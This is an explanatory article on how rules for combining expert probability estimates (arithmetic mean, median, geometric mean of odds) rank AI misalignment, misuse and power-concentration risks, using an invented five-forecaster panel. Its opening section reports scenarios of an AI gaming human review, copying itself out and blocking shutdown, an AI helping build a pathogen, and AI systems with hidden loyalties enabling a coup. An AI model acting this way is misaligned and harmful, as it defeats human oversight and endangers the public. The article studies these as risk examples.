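# How the rule for combining expert estimates changes which AI catastrophe risk ranks first

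## The three risks, the estimates and what ranking them means

Forecast aggregation combines several people's probabilities for one event into a single number. It matters most when no record of past cases can settle the question. No catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) has happened, so researchers can't count how often they occur and instead ask people who have studied the subject. The answers differ widely, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. Anyone who wants one ranking of the dangers must therefore choose an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the separate answers into one. Several rules have serious defenders, and different rules can rank different dangers first.

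The dangers compared here are misalignment, misuse and the concentration of power.

### Three risks

Misalignment is the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and humans lose control of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives a small example in which a system supplies confident answers that pass human checking, although it has learned enough to know that they are wrong. In a catastrophic case, a company might train a system to do research and reward it whenever its results pass human review. The system learns to aim at passing review rather than being right. It behaves well wherever reviewers look, so the company gives it more computers and more authority. Eventually it copies itself to machines outside the company and blocks every attempt to shut it down. The *International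 AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

Misuse is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) start from that attack in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and ask what a similar group could do with an AI assistant that knows biology. In a simple scenario, a few dozen people, none of them a virologist, ask such an assistant to help them make a new pathogen, and it does exactly what they ask. They release the pathogen, it spreads across the world before anyone can mount a defence, and millions die.

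Concentration of power ("concentration" for short) is the risk that a small group uses AI to take or keep lasting control over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Researchers worry that replacing these people with AI systems, which might not refuse, would remove this long-standing check. A post introducing the report on the forum LessWrong, *AI-enabled coups*, describes a fictional scenario in which the US government puts a Dr Reeves in charge of all advanced AI development in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system, including those that run the army's drones and tanks. When the president moves to escalate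 a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Power can become extremely concentrated without a coup. In a fictional scenario in *Extreme power concentration*, a page by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the executives of one AI company get their way through the AI advisers that a government council depends on, and hardly anyone notices. But not every great fortune or harsh government counts as extreme concentration. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets three conditions: AI must enable a few actors to acquire power, they must use it to disempower most people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

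The three risks overlap, and concentration of power is the hardest to separate from the others. Reeves uses AI deliberately to do harm, which sounds like misuse, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat the irreversible concentration of power as a form of malicious use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead places it among systemic risks, which come from the way AI fits into economies and governments. Concentration can also overlap with misalignment. Forethought describes a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal and later seize power for themselves. In the worked examples, a seizure of power by people counts as concentration, a takeover by AI systems counts as misalignment, and deliberate mass harm that leaves nobody in lasting control counts as misuse.

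### Probability, odds and log-odds

A probability given to an event that has never happened is a degree of belief. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They warn that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 20% probability would be roughly as willing to bet on it as on drawing the one red ball from a bag of five.

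The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and ln(0.25) is about −1.39. Raising e to the power of the log-odds gives back the odds, 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives back the probability, 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, or 20%.

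A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Lower probabilities have negative log-odds, and the scale is symmetrical, so 80% is at +1.39 and 20% is at −1.39. The most important property of this scale for combining forecasts is that it stretches out the ends. In plain probability, 0.1% and 2% are less than two percentage points apart, while 20% and 60% are forty points apart. In log-odds, the first gap is 3.0 and the second is only 1.8. Near zero, odds and probability are almost equal (2% has odds of 0.0204), so differences in log-odds there depend on the ratio between the probabilities. Dividing an estimate by ten lowers its log-odds by about 2.3, whether it starts at 2% or 0.2%.

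Which of the two scales measures disagreement better is a real question, and much of the quarrel between aggregation rules comes down to it.

### A panel of five

The five forecasters in the table below and their estimates are invented, with the numbers chosen so that the common rules for combining them produce different rankings. Each forecaster estimates the probability that each risk causes a catastrophe of the same severity by the same date.

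| Forecaster | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration | Puts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 10% | Concentration |
| 2 | 0.5% | 6% | 12% | Concentration |
| 3 | 2% | 4% | 8% | Concentration |
| 4 | 20% | 7% | 0.2% | Misalignment |
| 5 | 60% | 5% | 0.1% | Misalignment |

Of the five forecasters, three rank concentration first, two rank misalignment first, and all five rank misuse second. They nearly agree about misuse, where the highest estimate is less than twice the lowest. The highest estimate is 120 times the lowest for concentration and 600 times the lowest for misalignment. The forecasters who worry about misalignment dismiss concentration, and vice versa. This pattern is what one would expect if they held different worldviews, meaning different background assumptions about what advanced AI is and how it will behave.

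Three rules use only the data in this table. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the five probabilities divided by five. The median is the middle estimate when the five are sorted. The geometric mean of odds averages the five log-odds and converts the result back to a probability.

| Rule | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16.5% | 5.4% | 6.1% | Misalignment |
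| Median | 2% | 5% | 8% | Concentration |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 5.3% | 1.9% | Misuse |

Each rule ranks a different risk first from the same fifteen numbers, including one that no forecaster on the panel ranked first. The combined estimate for misuse stays between 5% and 5.4%, but misuse ranks last under the arithmetic mean and first under the geometric mean of odds because the estimates for the other two risks change much more. Misalignment is five times as probable under the arithmetic mean as under the geometric mean of odds, and concentration is four times as probable under the median as under the geometric mean of odds.

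A fourth rule, track-record weighting, gives more weight to forecasters whose earlier predictions were more accurate. It requires a record of those predictions, which this table does not contain.

Someone who saw only the first row of results would have no reason to expect the results in the other two. The slide deck *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) lists relying only on arithmetic means as a common problem in the field.

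### A stated harm by a stated date

In these tables, the risk that "ranks first" is the most probable of the three at a stated level of harm by a stated date. Changing the level of harm or the date changes the probabilities, possibly by more than any choice of combining rule would.

Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of reaching that level within five years. Earlier forecasting tournaments, which set the bar at 800 million deaths, gave estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap to their more lenient definition, though the tournaments also asked different people. Deaths are an awkward measure for concentration of power, since a permanent dictatorship might kill few people and still be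 among the worst things that could happen. The scale in their 2026 study therefore also described harms that can't be counted, and it placed "authoritarian lock-in" at the catastrophic level alongside a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the two may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. If so, a ranking on that scale compares a larger harm from one risk with a smaller harm from another.

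The period an estimate covers can matter as much. Suppose two forecasters agree that a certain catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening in any given year. One gives a 1% chance over the next five years, and the other gives a 14% chance over the next seventy-five. Anyone who pools those answers will report a fourteenfold disagreement, although the forecasters agree completely. The slide deck also lists this fault, along with averaging estimates of extinction, collapse and lesser catastrophes together.

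Estimates also depend on what experts assume the world will do to reduce the risks. When Saeri and colleagues told their experts to assume pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the probability for misalignment fell by eight percentage points, to 9%, and the probabilities for the other risks fell by different amounts. The invented panel avoids all of these problems because we stipulate that its members answer one question under one set of assumptions, which is seldom true of real estimates.

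### The most probable risk and the first to work on

Even a perfect ranking of risks by probability would not show which to prioritise. The risk-management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, advises organisations to weight the likelihood of each risk by its impact and to allocate effort in proportion to the expected harm. This accounts for severity but not for what the effort would achieve. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* describes an informal framework that compares problems by their scale, how solvable they are and how many resources they already attract. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* measures solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, which might be anywhere from 1% for a hard problem to 10% or far more for an easy one.

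Ranking the risks by probability can give a very different order from ranking them by how much extra spending would reduce them. In an example with invented budgets, the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing misalignment and $20 million on preventing concentration, doubling either budget would remove a twentieth of that risk, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad. The probabilities are the panel's arithmetic means, 16.5% for misalignment and 6.1% for concentration. An extra $1 billion for misalignment would lower its probability by about 0.83 percentage points, or 0.017 points for every $20 million. An extra $20 million for concentration would lower its probability by 0.30 points, about eighteen times as much. On these assumptions, the next dollar should go to concentration even though misalignment is nearly three times as probable.

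Each estimate is multiplied by the severity of the risk, so if concentration did only a tenth as much harm as misalignment, its 0.30 would count as 0.03, still nearly twice the figure for misalignment. The *AI-enabled coups* post argues similarly, without the arithmetic, that even if a takeover by humans were a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI, the case for preventing it would be strong because so few people work on it. 80,000 Hours agrees about the neglect, and knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-enabled concentration of power, and fewer who do so full time.

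One commenter under the post raised a good objection to this reasoning. The sum above treats the two risks as separate, but a successful human takeover would end much of the competition that makes an AI takeover likely. If a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it, then anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should be wary of preventing the human one, because doing so leaves the world exposed to the larger loss. A reply disputed the assumption that a coup mostly displaces AI takeovers. Someone who uses AI to seize a country has to rely on the systems while most humans oppose him, and misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. If they hand the power back, they were probably already well aligned, and an AI takeover was unlikely with or without the coup.

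Neither side could settle the matter in general, because the answer depends on how a particular measure changes both probabilities. Audits that search AI systems for hidden loyalties would help against either kind of takeover, but other defences against a coup might make an AI takeover more likely. Ranking the risks by probability, under any rule, does not show which kind a measure is.

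## The arithmetic mean of probabilities

The arithmetic mean is the rule most people try first. For n forecasters who give an event the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is:

combined probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces it back at least to Stone in 1961. The weighted version multiplies each probability by a weight before adding:

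combined probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights in a weighted mean cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), each weight represents how much the person combining the forecasts trusts that expert. The plain mean gives each of n experts a weight of 1/n. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) gives the example of three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The plain mean is 50%. If the third gets a weight of 1/5 because they work on something other than polio, and the others get 2/5 each, the mean falls to 46%.

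On the five-forecaster panel, the plain mean puts misalignment first by more than ten points, although three of the five forecasters rank it last.

### Sensitivity to the highest estimate

Forecaster 5's estimate of 60%, divided by five, contributes 12 of the 16.5 percentage points in misalignment's mean. Forecaster 4 contributes another 4, and the other three together contribute about half a point. The table shows the results without forecaster 5 and, separately, the results after discarding the highest and lowest estimates of each risk before averaging. *Forecast combinations* calls the second method a "trimmed opinion pool".

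| Panel | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five forecasters | 16.5% | 5.4% | 6.1% | Misalignment |
| Without forecaster 5 | 5.7% | 5.5% | 7.6% | Concentration |
| Highest and lowest dropped | 7.5% | 5.3% | 6.1% | Misalignment |

Removing one person changes the winner. Trimming doesn't, because forecaster 4's 20% survives the trim and takes over the role of the 60%.

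If forecaster 5 stays, the 60% estimate must fall below 7.7% for misalignment to lose first place. Misalignment also loses first place if forecaster 5 keeps the 60% estimate but has a weight of less than about 3%, with the other four sharing the rest equally. Low estimates have much less influence. If forecasters 1, 2 and 3 all changed their misalignment estimates to zero, the mean would fall only from 16.5% to 16%.

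### When the average is exactly right

This sensitivity looks like a defect, but there is a situation in which it is exactly what one should want. Suppose that each forecaster works from a model of how AI will develop, that exactly one of the five models is right, and that nobody can tell which. Write Mᵢ for the hypothesis that forecaster i's model is the right one. By the law of total probability, the chance of an event is the chance of each hypothesis, multiplied by the chance of the event if that hypothesis holds, summed over all the hypotheses:

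P(catastrophe) = P(M₁) × P(catastrophe if M₁) + … + P(M₅) × P(catastrophe if M₅)

If forecaster i's model is right, the chance of a catastrophe is pᵢ. When exactly one of the five models is right and each is equally likely to be that one, the overall chance is the arithmetic mean of the five estimates. If the models are not equally likely to be right, it is the weighted mean, with each estimate weighted by the probability that the forecaster's model is right. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) likewise gives the weighted average as the correct rule when one of two alternative interpretations applies.

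On this reading, the 16.5% for misalignment means there is one chance in five that the catastrophe is 60% likely, one in five that it is 20% likely, and three in five that it is 2% likely or less.

Suppose two surveyors inspect a house where a guest plans to sleep. One puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50%, and the other at one in ten trillion. The arithmetic mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, which would make the house safer than most. If one surveyor is right and the guest has no idea which, the correct figure is 25%, because there is a 50% chance that the 50% estimate is right. The guest should sleep elsewhere, and the advice would be the same if the second surveyor had said one in a thousand or one in a trillion trillion.

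However, the 25% is correct only for tonight. Applied to every night, it would mean that the house should last about four nights, but there is an even chance that the second surveyor is right and the house will stand for a very long time. The weights have to change as evidence arrives. Elkin and Pettigrew set out a rule, due to Raiffa, by which a forecaster's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. The first surveyor gave the house one chance in 128 of surviving seven nights, and the second thought it almost certain to survive them. If it is still standing after a week, the first surveyor's weight falls from a half to 1/129, and the chance of a collapse on the eighth night is about 0.4%. Likewise, anyone who averages forecasters' annual probabilities of an AI catastrophe should not reuse the same average every year.

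One also cannot multiply two averages to find the chance that both events happen. Suppose every forecaster regards misalignment and concentration as independent, so that either catastrophe would leave the chance of the other unchanged. Multiplying each forecaster's two estimates and then averaging the products gives a 0.07% chance of both. Multiplying the two averages gives 1%, fifteen times as much. Elkin and Pettigrew show that a group that averages its probabilities but still treats the events as independent can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The remedy is to calculate each forecaster's answer to the whole question before averaging.

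### The wider case for the rule

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean as the better "quick and dirty heuristic". Its main arguments include the argument from one right model and the point that averaged probabilities still add up correctly when an event is divided into separate cases.

The post begins with someone who will bet on an event at odds of 1 to 99 and against it at odds of 1 to 9, but will take neither side at odds in between. Their probability must lie between 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean of the two limits is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The post's explanation for the gap between the limits is that a stranger who offers to take the other side may know something, so a careful bettor demands better terms than their own probability would justify. The limits are then the probabilities the bettor would move to on learning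 that an informed opponent was on one side or the other. The bettor's current probability should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely the bettor is to end up at each, and this is an arithmetic mean.

That last step is sound, since it applies the law of total probability again, but it gives a weighted mean without fixing the weights. A bettor who thought they were three times as likely to end up at 1% as at 10% would have a probability of 3.25%, almost exactly the answer the argument was meant to reject. The argument also concerns where one person's probability would end up. Extending it to a panel requires treating each forecaster's estimate as the probability one would adopt on learning that this forecaster was the one who knew, which is another form of the assumption that one model is right. The bet illustrates the main argument but adds little independent support.

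The post's point about decisions is stronger. Suppose a person can have 10 units of some good for certain, or gamble on 500 units with an unknown probability of success. One expert puts that probability at 10% and the other at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth about 25 units and is clearly the better choice. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, so the gamble is worth about 5 units and the person should decline. If the second expert's estimate falls to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean still makes the gamble worth about 25 units, while the geometric mean makes it almost worthless. As long as there is an even chance that the first expert is right, the gamble is a good one. Expected value is proportional to probability, so an expected-value calculation should use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

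The post also defends the mean as robust, because one unreliable source among many can't move it far. A single forecaster in a panel of n can shift it by at most 1/n, whereas log-odds are unbounded, so one forecaster can shift their mean by any amount. The mean is robust in percentage points, but for rare events a small shift in percentage points can be a large relative change. If 99 forecasters put a risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 60%, the mean is 0.7%, seven times what the other 99 estimated. On a panel of five, one forecaster can shift the mean by up to 20 percentage points, enough to decide a ranking in which the other risks stand at 5% or 6%.

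### Where the premises fail

The main argument works only if one forecaster has taken all the available information into account, the others have nothing useful to add, and no one can tell which forecaster is the informed one, even after seeing the estimates.

The first two conditions fail when the forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, as the post's author accepts. Suppose that an event starts at 50%, and two experts each collect independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each expert's evidence is three to one against the event, so the combined evidence is nine to one against, and the right answer is 10%, lower than either estimate. If the starting point had been 10% and both experts had moved up to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25% in both cases. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a simpler example, in which a monster is hiding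 under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and sees nothing, and another looks under the second and sees nothing. Anyone who heard both reports would be nearly sure that the monster was under the third bed, but the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities for that bed is only 49.98%.

Elkin and Pettigrew report a related difficulty for people who know nothing about a subject and want to defer to experts. Such a person might adopt either of two experts' probabilities after hearing only that one, and the average after hearing both. No consistent set of beliefs allows this unless the experts never disagree. To adopt the first expert's 10% while planning to average, the person must expect the second expert's answer to be 10% on average, and the same applies with the experts swapped. Both expectations can hold only if the two answers always match. Someone who believes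 that one expert is right and the other has nothing to add can avoid the problem, but only by not adopting either expert's probability on its own.

### Averages and accuracy

The arithmetic mean can also be defended without assuming which expert is right. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the misalignment catastrophe happens, the panel's five scores average 0.750, while the combined forecast of 16.5% scores 0.697. If it doesn't happen, the panel averages 0.080 and the combined forecast scores 0.027. The combined forecast is better by 0.053 either way. Elkin and Pettigrew show that the average error of the individuals always exceeds the error of their mean by exactly the variance of the estimates. Using the mean therefore gives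 a lower expected error than picking a forecaster at random, and the gain grows with the disagreement. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines repeated forecasts by an AI system, derives the same guarantee and notes that the proof does not extend to averages of log-odds, although those sometimes did better in practice.

The guarantee is modest. For misalignment, any number between about 13.4% and 28.3% would also beat a random pick, whether or not a catastrophe happened. The mean only has the largest guaranteed margin, and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes how the rule with that property depends on the scoring method. Under a logarithmic score, it is the geometric mean of odds. Beating a random pick is also a low standard, since forecasters 1, 2 and 3 will each have scored far better than the mean if no catastrophe happens.

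Elkin and Pettigrew also present a result about all the risks together. Unless a group's probabilities are a weighted mean of its members' probabilities, with the same weights for every question, there is an alternative set that every member expects to be more accurate. The panel's geometric means of odds are not such a weighted mean. All five forecasters, judging by their own estimates, would expect a better total Brier score from 5.3% for misalignment, 4.6% for misuse and 6.6% for concentration. Elkin and Pettigrew think this matters most when the members have to stand behind a common figure, as a board or a committee must. The result is a good argument for using some weighted mean, but not for equal weights. The alternative set above puts about four-fifths of the weight on forecaster 3 and the rest on forecaster 4, and it ranks concentration first.

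### One very high estimate

The most common complaint about the arithmetic mean is that one extreme forecaster can lift a risk to the top of the ranking, while it makes almost no difference how firmly the others rule it out. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10%, and an insider with private information puts it at 0.1%. The mean is 5.05%. If the insider's information were strong enough to justify 0.01%, the mean would be 5.005%. Critics say a tenfold difference in the better-informed person's estimate should affect the result more than this.

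Part of the reply is that the example assumes the insider is better informed. Anyone who knows this should give the insider more weight under any rule. If nobody knows which of the two is right, the mean rightly changes very little when the insider's estimate falls from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. With either estimate, the event will almost certainly not happen if the insider is right, and the outsider is still as likely as before to be right.

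An expert can also assign a tiny probability without strong evidence. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts predict the next twenty flips of a coin. The first gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The second gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The first expert's estimate for that sequence is far more extreme, but the second expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin.

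If exactly one of the five forecasters' models is right, and each is equally likely to be, misalignment should rank first, and forecaster 5's 60% estimate should determine that ranking. Whether rival worldviews meet these conditions is disputed.

The objection holds when the high estimate is careless. A commenter under the post imagined ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say one in a hundred million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is about one in a hundred and the tickets look like a bargain. Someone replied that plain averaging is wrong when the true probability is fairly well known, as it is for a lottery, and then described a case with the same numbers. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine of them reason from the length of the sequence and say one in a hundred million. The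 tenth has looked it up in a database, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The tenth person is right about the virus but wrong about the lottery, even though the ten numbers are the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how each person arrived at their estimate, which counts against every fixed averaging rule, including the arithmetic mean.

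If forecaster 5 chose 60% without much thought, the assumption that all five are equally likely to be right is false, and the natural correction is to give forecaster 5 a smaller weight. But misalignment stays first until that weight falls to about an eighth of each of the others, and few people could defend a discount that large without a record of forecaster 5's earlier predictions.

Careless errors also push the arithmetic mean upwards when the risk is small. Suppose that all the forecasters share the same model and the true figure is 1%, but half of them mistakenly say about 10% and half say about 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, five times too high, and asking more people will not bring it down. Because no forecaster has a rival model that might be right, the differences between them are only noise, which averaging on the log-odds scale would largely cancel.

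## The geometric mean of odds

On the log-odds scale, an estimate ten times too high and an estimate ten times too low almost cancel. The geometric mean of odds is the average taken on that scale. For n forecasters whose odds are o₁ to oₙ, it is:

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Averaging the n log-odds and converting the result back gives the same answer as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Statisticians call the rule logarithmic pooling. Its weighted version raises each forecaster's odds to the power of that forecaster's weight, and the weights must add up to 1.

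The table shows the working for misalignment and misuse on the five-forecaster panel.

| Forecaster | Misalignment | Log-odds | Misuse | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −6.91 | 5% | −2.94 |
| 2 | 0.5% | −5.29 | 6% | −2.75 |
| 3 | 2% | −3.89 | 4% | −3.18 |
| 4 | 20% | −1.39 | 7% | −2.59 |
| 5 | 60% | +0.41 | 5% | −2.94 |
| Mean | | −3.41 | | −2.88 |

For misalignment, the mean log-odds of −3.41 give odds of e^−3.41 = 0.033 and a probability of 0.033 / 1.033 = 3.2%. For misuse, the mean log-odds of −2.88 give odds of e^−2.88 = 0.056 and a probability of 0.056 / 1.056 = 5.3%. For concentration, the mean log-odds of −3.95 give a probability of 1.9%.

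### A winner that nobody chose

Misuse comes first although no forecaster ranks it first. This happens because the rule compares risks by ratios. Forecasters 1, 2 and 3 each think concentration is twice as probable as misuse. Forecaster 4 thinks misuse is 35 times as probable as concentration, and forecaster 5 thinks it is 50 times as probable. The three ratios favoring concentration multiply to 8, while the two favoring misuse multiply to 1,750.

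Misalignment ranks below misuse for the same reason. Forecasters 4 and 5 give misalignment higher odds than misuse, by factors of about 3 and 28, which multiply to about 95. Forecasters 1, 2 and 3 give misuse higher odds, by factors of about 53, 13 and 2, which multiply to about 1,360. Each of the two alarming risks has some forecasters who consider it nearly impossible, and their estimates lower its combined odds more than the high estimates raise them, while no forecaster puts misuse below 4%.

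Whether this is a good way to choose depends on what a very low estimate means. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden consider one expert who gives an event 0.1% and another who gives it 50%. The arithmetic mean is about 25% and the logarithmic pool is about 3%. They think 3% is more sensible if both experts are calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they give 0.1% happen one time in a thousand. A calibrated expert needs strong evidence to reach 0.1%, while an expert at 50% may have none. The rule can also combine evidence that different experts hold. In the earlier example of the monster under one of three beds, a version of the rule applied to all three beds at once gives the third bed a probability of about 95%.

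The argument here depends heavily on the assumption that the experts are calibrated. When Neyman and Roughgarden drop it, they find that an expert who is almost certain and wrong can do unlimited damage to the pool, because the pool is then almost certain and wrong too. Nobody can check whether forecaster 1's 0.1% for misalignment is calibrated, because that would take a long record of comparable situations, whether or not they ended in catastrophe.

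### Sensitivity to low estimates

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to the lowest estimates than the arithmetic mean, which depends mainly on the highest. If forecasters 4 and 5 each put concentration at 2.1% instead of 0.2% and 0.1%, they would still be the panel's sceptics, but the geometric mean for concentration would rise from 1.9% to 5.4%, moving it to first place, just ahead of misuse. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 6.1% to 6.8%.

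Misalignment's rank is similarly sensitive to a single forecaster's estimate. If forecaster 1 alone raised their misalignment estimate from 0.1% to 1.5%, misalignment would overtake misuse. Forecaster 5 would have to raise theirs from 60% to about 96% to have the same effect.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to differences between very small estimates, which can be useful. In the earlier example, where the outsider says 10% and the insider says 0.1%, it gives 1.04%. If the insider's estimate falls to 0.01%, the combined figure falls to 0.33%. But people are bad at judging very small probabilities. A forecaster who thinks a catastrophe "very unlikely" may write 0.1% or 0.01% without any evidence that separates the two, and on a panel of five, writing the lower figure divides the combined odds by about 1.6.

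The rule fails when any estimate is exactly zero, because the odds are then zero and so is any product that contains them. If forecaster 5 wrote 0% for misuse instead of 5%, the combined probability of misuse would be zero, whatever the other four believed, and misuse would drop from first place to last. Similarly, an estimate of 100% forces the result to 100%.

The usual fix is to replace the zero with a less extreme number. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, combines historical frequencies that might be relevant to the danger from superhuman AI, and replaces any 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value in the set. Applying this rule to the panel would change forecaster 5's estimate for misuse from 0% to 4%, the lowest of the other estimates, and misuse would return to first place at 5.1%.

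Under this repair, a forecaster who calls an event impossible can lower the result less than one who gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance. If forecaster 5 wrote 0% for concentration, the repair would change it to forecaster 4's 0.2%, and concentration would come out at 2.2%. With forecaster 5's actual estimate of 0.1%, it comes out at 1.9%. Some defenders of the rule would ignore anyone who answers zero, because they think that person isn't taking the question seriously. Others clip every estimate to a fixed range, but then the choice of lower limit can affect the ranking.

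### Updating on shared evidence

The most admired theoretical property of the geometric mean of odds is external Bayesianity, which means that combining the forecasts and then updating on evidence gives the same answer as updating each forecast and then combining them. Each update follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

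Suppose two forecasters give a catastrophe probabilities of 20% and 50%, so their odds are 0.25 and 1. They then see evidence that both consider four times as probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not.

- Combining first gives odds of √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 2, or 67%.
- Updating first gives odds of 1 and 4. Combining them gives √(1 × 4) = 2, which is again 67%.

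The arithmetic mean fails the test. Averaging the experts' estimates first gives 35%, which the evidence raises to 68.3%. Updating each estimate first gives 50% and 80%, which average 65%. A committee that used the arithmetic mean would therefore report a different figure depending on whether it polled its experts before or after the evidence came in. The geometric mean of odds avoids this as long as the experts agree on how strong the evidence is.

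A serious objection is that the evidence also bears on which forecaster to trust, and equal weights ignore that. Suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the catastrophe was coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The forecaster at 50% would have given this evidence a 50% chance of appearing, and the forecaster at 20% would have given it a 32% chance. Under the rule for revising weights described in the previous section, the first forecaster should therefore now have 61% of the weight. With those weights, the geometric mean of odds after the update is 70%, which no longer matches the 67% from combining the forecasts before updating.

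When its weights change in this way, the arithmetic mean gives 61% of the weight to the updated 80% and 39% to the updated 50%. The result is 68.3%, the same figure as combining first. The geometric mean of odds passes the test if evidence never changes how much each forecaster deserves to be trusted, while the arithmetic mean passes if evidence changes their weights by Bayes' rule. Where forecasters start from different models of AI, evidence about AI should probably change their credibility.

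### Tests of accuracy

The practical case for the geometric mean of odds is that it has predicted real outcomes well. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. Its formula takes the geometric mean of odds and then moves the result further from 50% by a factor fitted to the data. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the formula had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and some more elaborate methods, although the real forecasts did not follow the statistical distribution it assumes. Without the adjustment, the geometric mean of odds still beat the arithmetic mean and the median on the same data.

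A second test used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. The table gives Brier scores. In the last column, more recently updated forecasts have more weight.

| Rule | All forecasters equal | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

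The three rules ranked in the same order under the logarithmic score. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds improved the unweighted score by 0.008, half the improvement from keeping the arithmetic mean and giving more weight to recent forecasts (0.016).

The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves scored slightly better than all three of these rules, but it is not a consistent way to combine forecasts. For estimates of 1% and 30%, it gives a 5.5% chance that the event happens and an 83% chance that it doesn't, which add up to only 89%. It did well because Metaculus forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes", and this rule pulls every answer towards zero. The advantage disappeared in a later run of the test. A rule can score best in such a test by happening to correct the bias of one group of forecasters.

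Older evidence is more neutral between the two rules. In a 1978 experiment, eleven groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, and the geometric mean of odds and the arithmetic mean performed about equally well. The individual answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules seldom disagree by much. When every estimate is between 10% and 90%, the rules typically differ by less than three percentage points.

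Four of the panel's fifteen catastrophe estimates are below 1%, but the Metaculus test contained no forecasts that low because it read them from a grid that ran from 1% to 99%. The events it covered were also not generally rare, since 36% of a slightly larger set of the same site's questions had resolved as "yes". Even with many rare events, a test would have difficulty separating the rules by Brier score. If an event has a true chance of 0.1%, a rule that gives 1% is ten times too high, but its expected score is worse by only 0.00008, a hundredth of the gap between the two means in the Metaculus test. These studies are good evidence for using the geometric mean of odds on ordinary geopolitical questions, but they can't show whether it handles a disagreement between 0.1% and 60% correctly.

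### Extremising

The push in the formula of Satopää and colleagues is called extremising. It multiplies the combined log-odds by a factor above one:

extremised log-odds = a × mean log-odds

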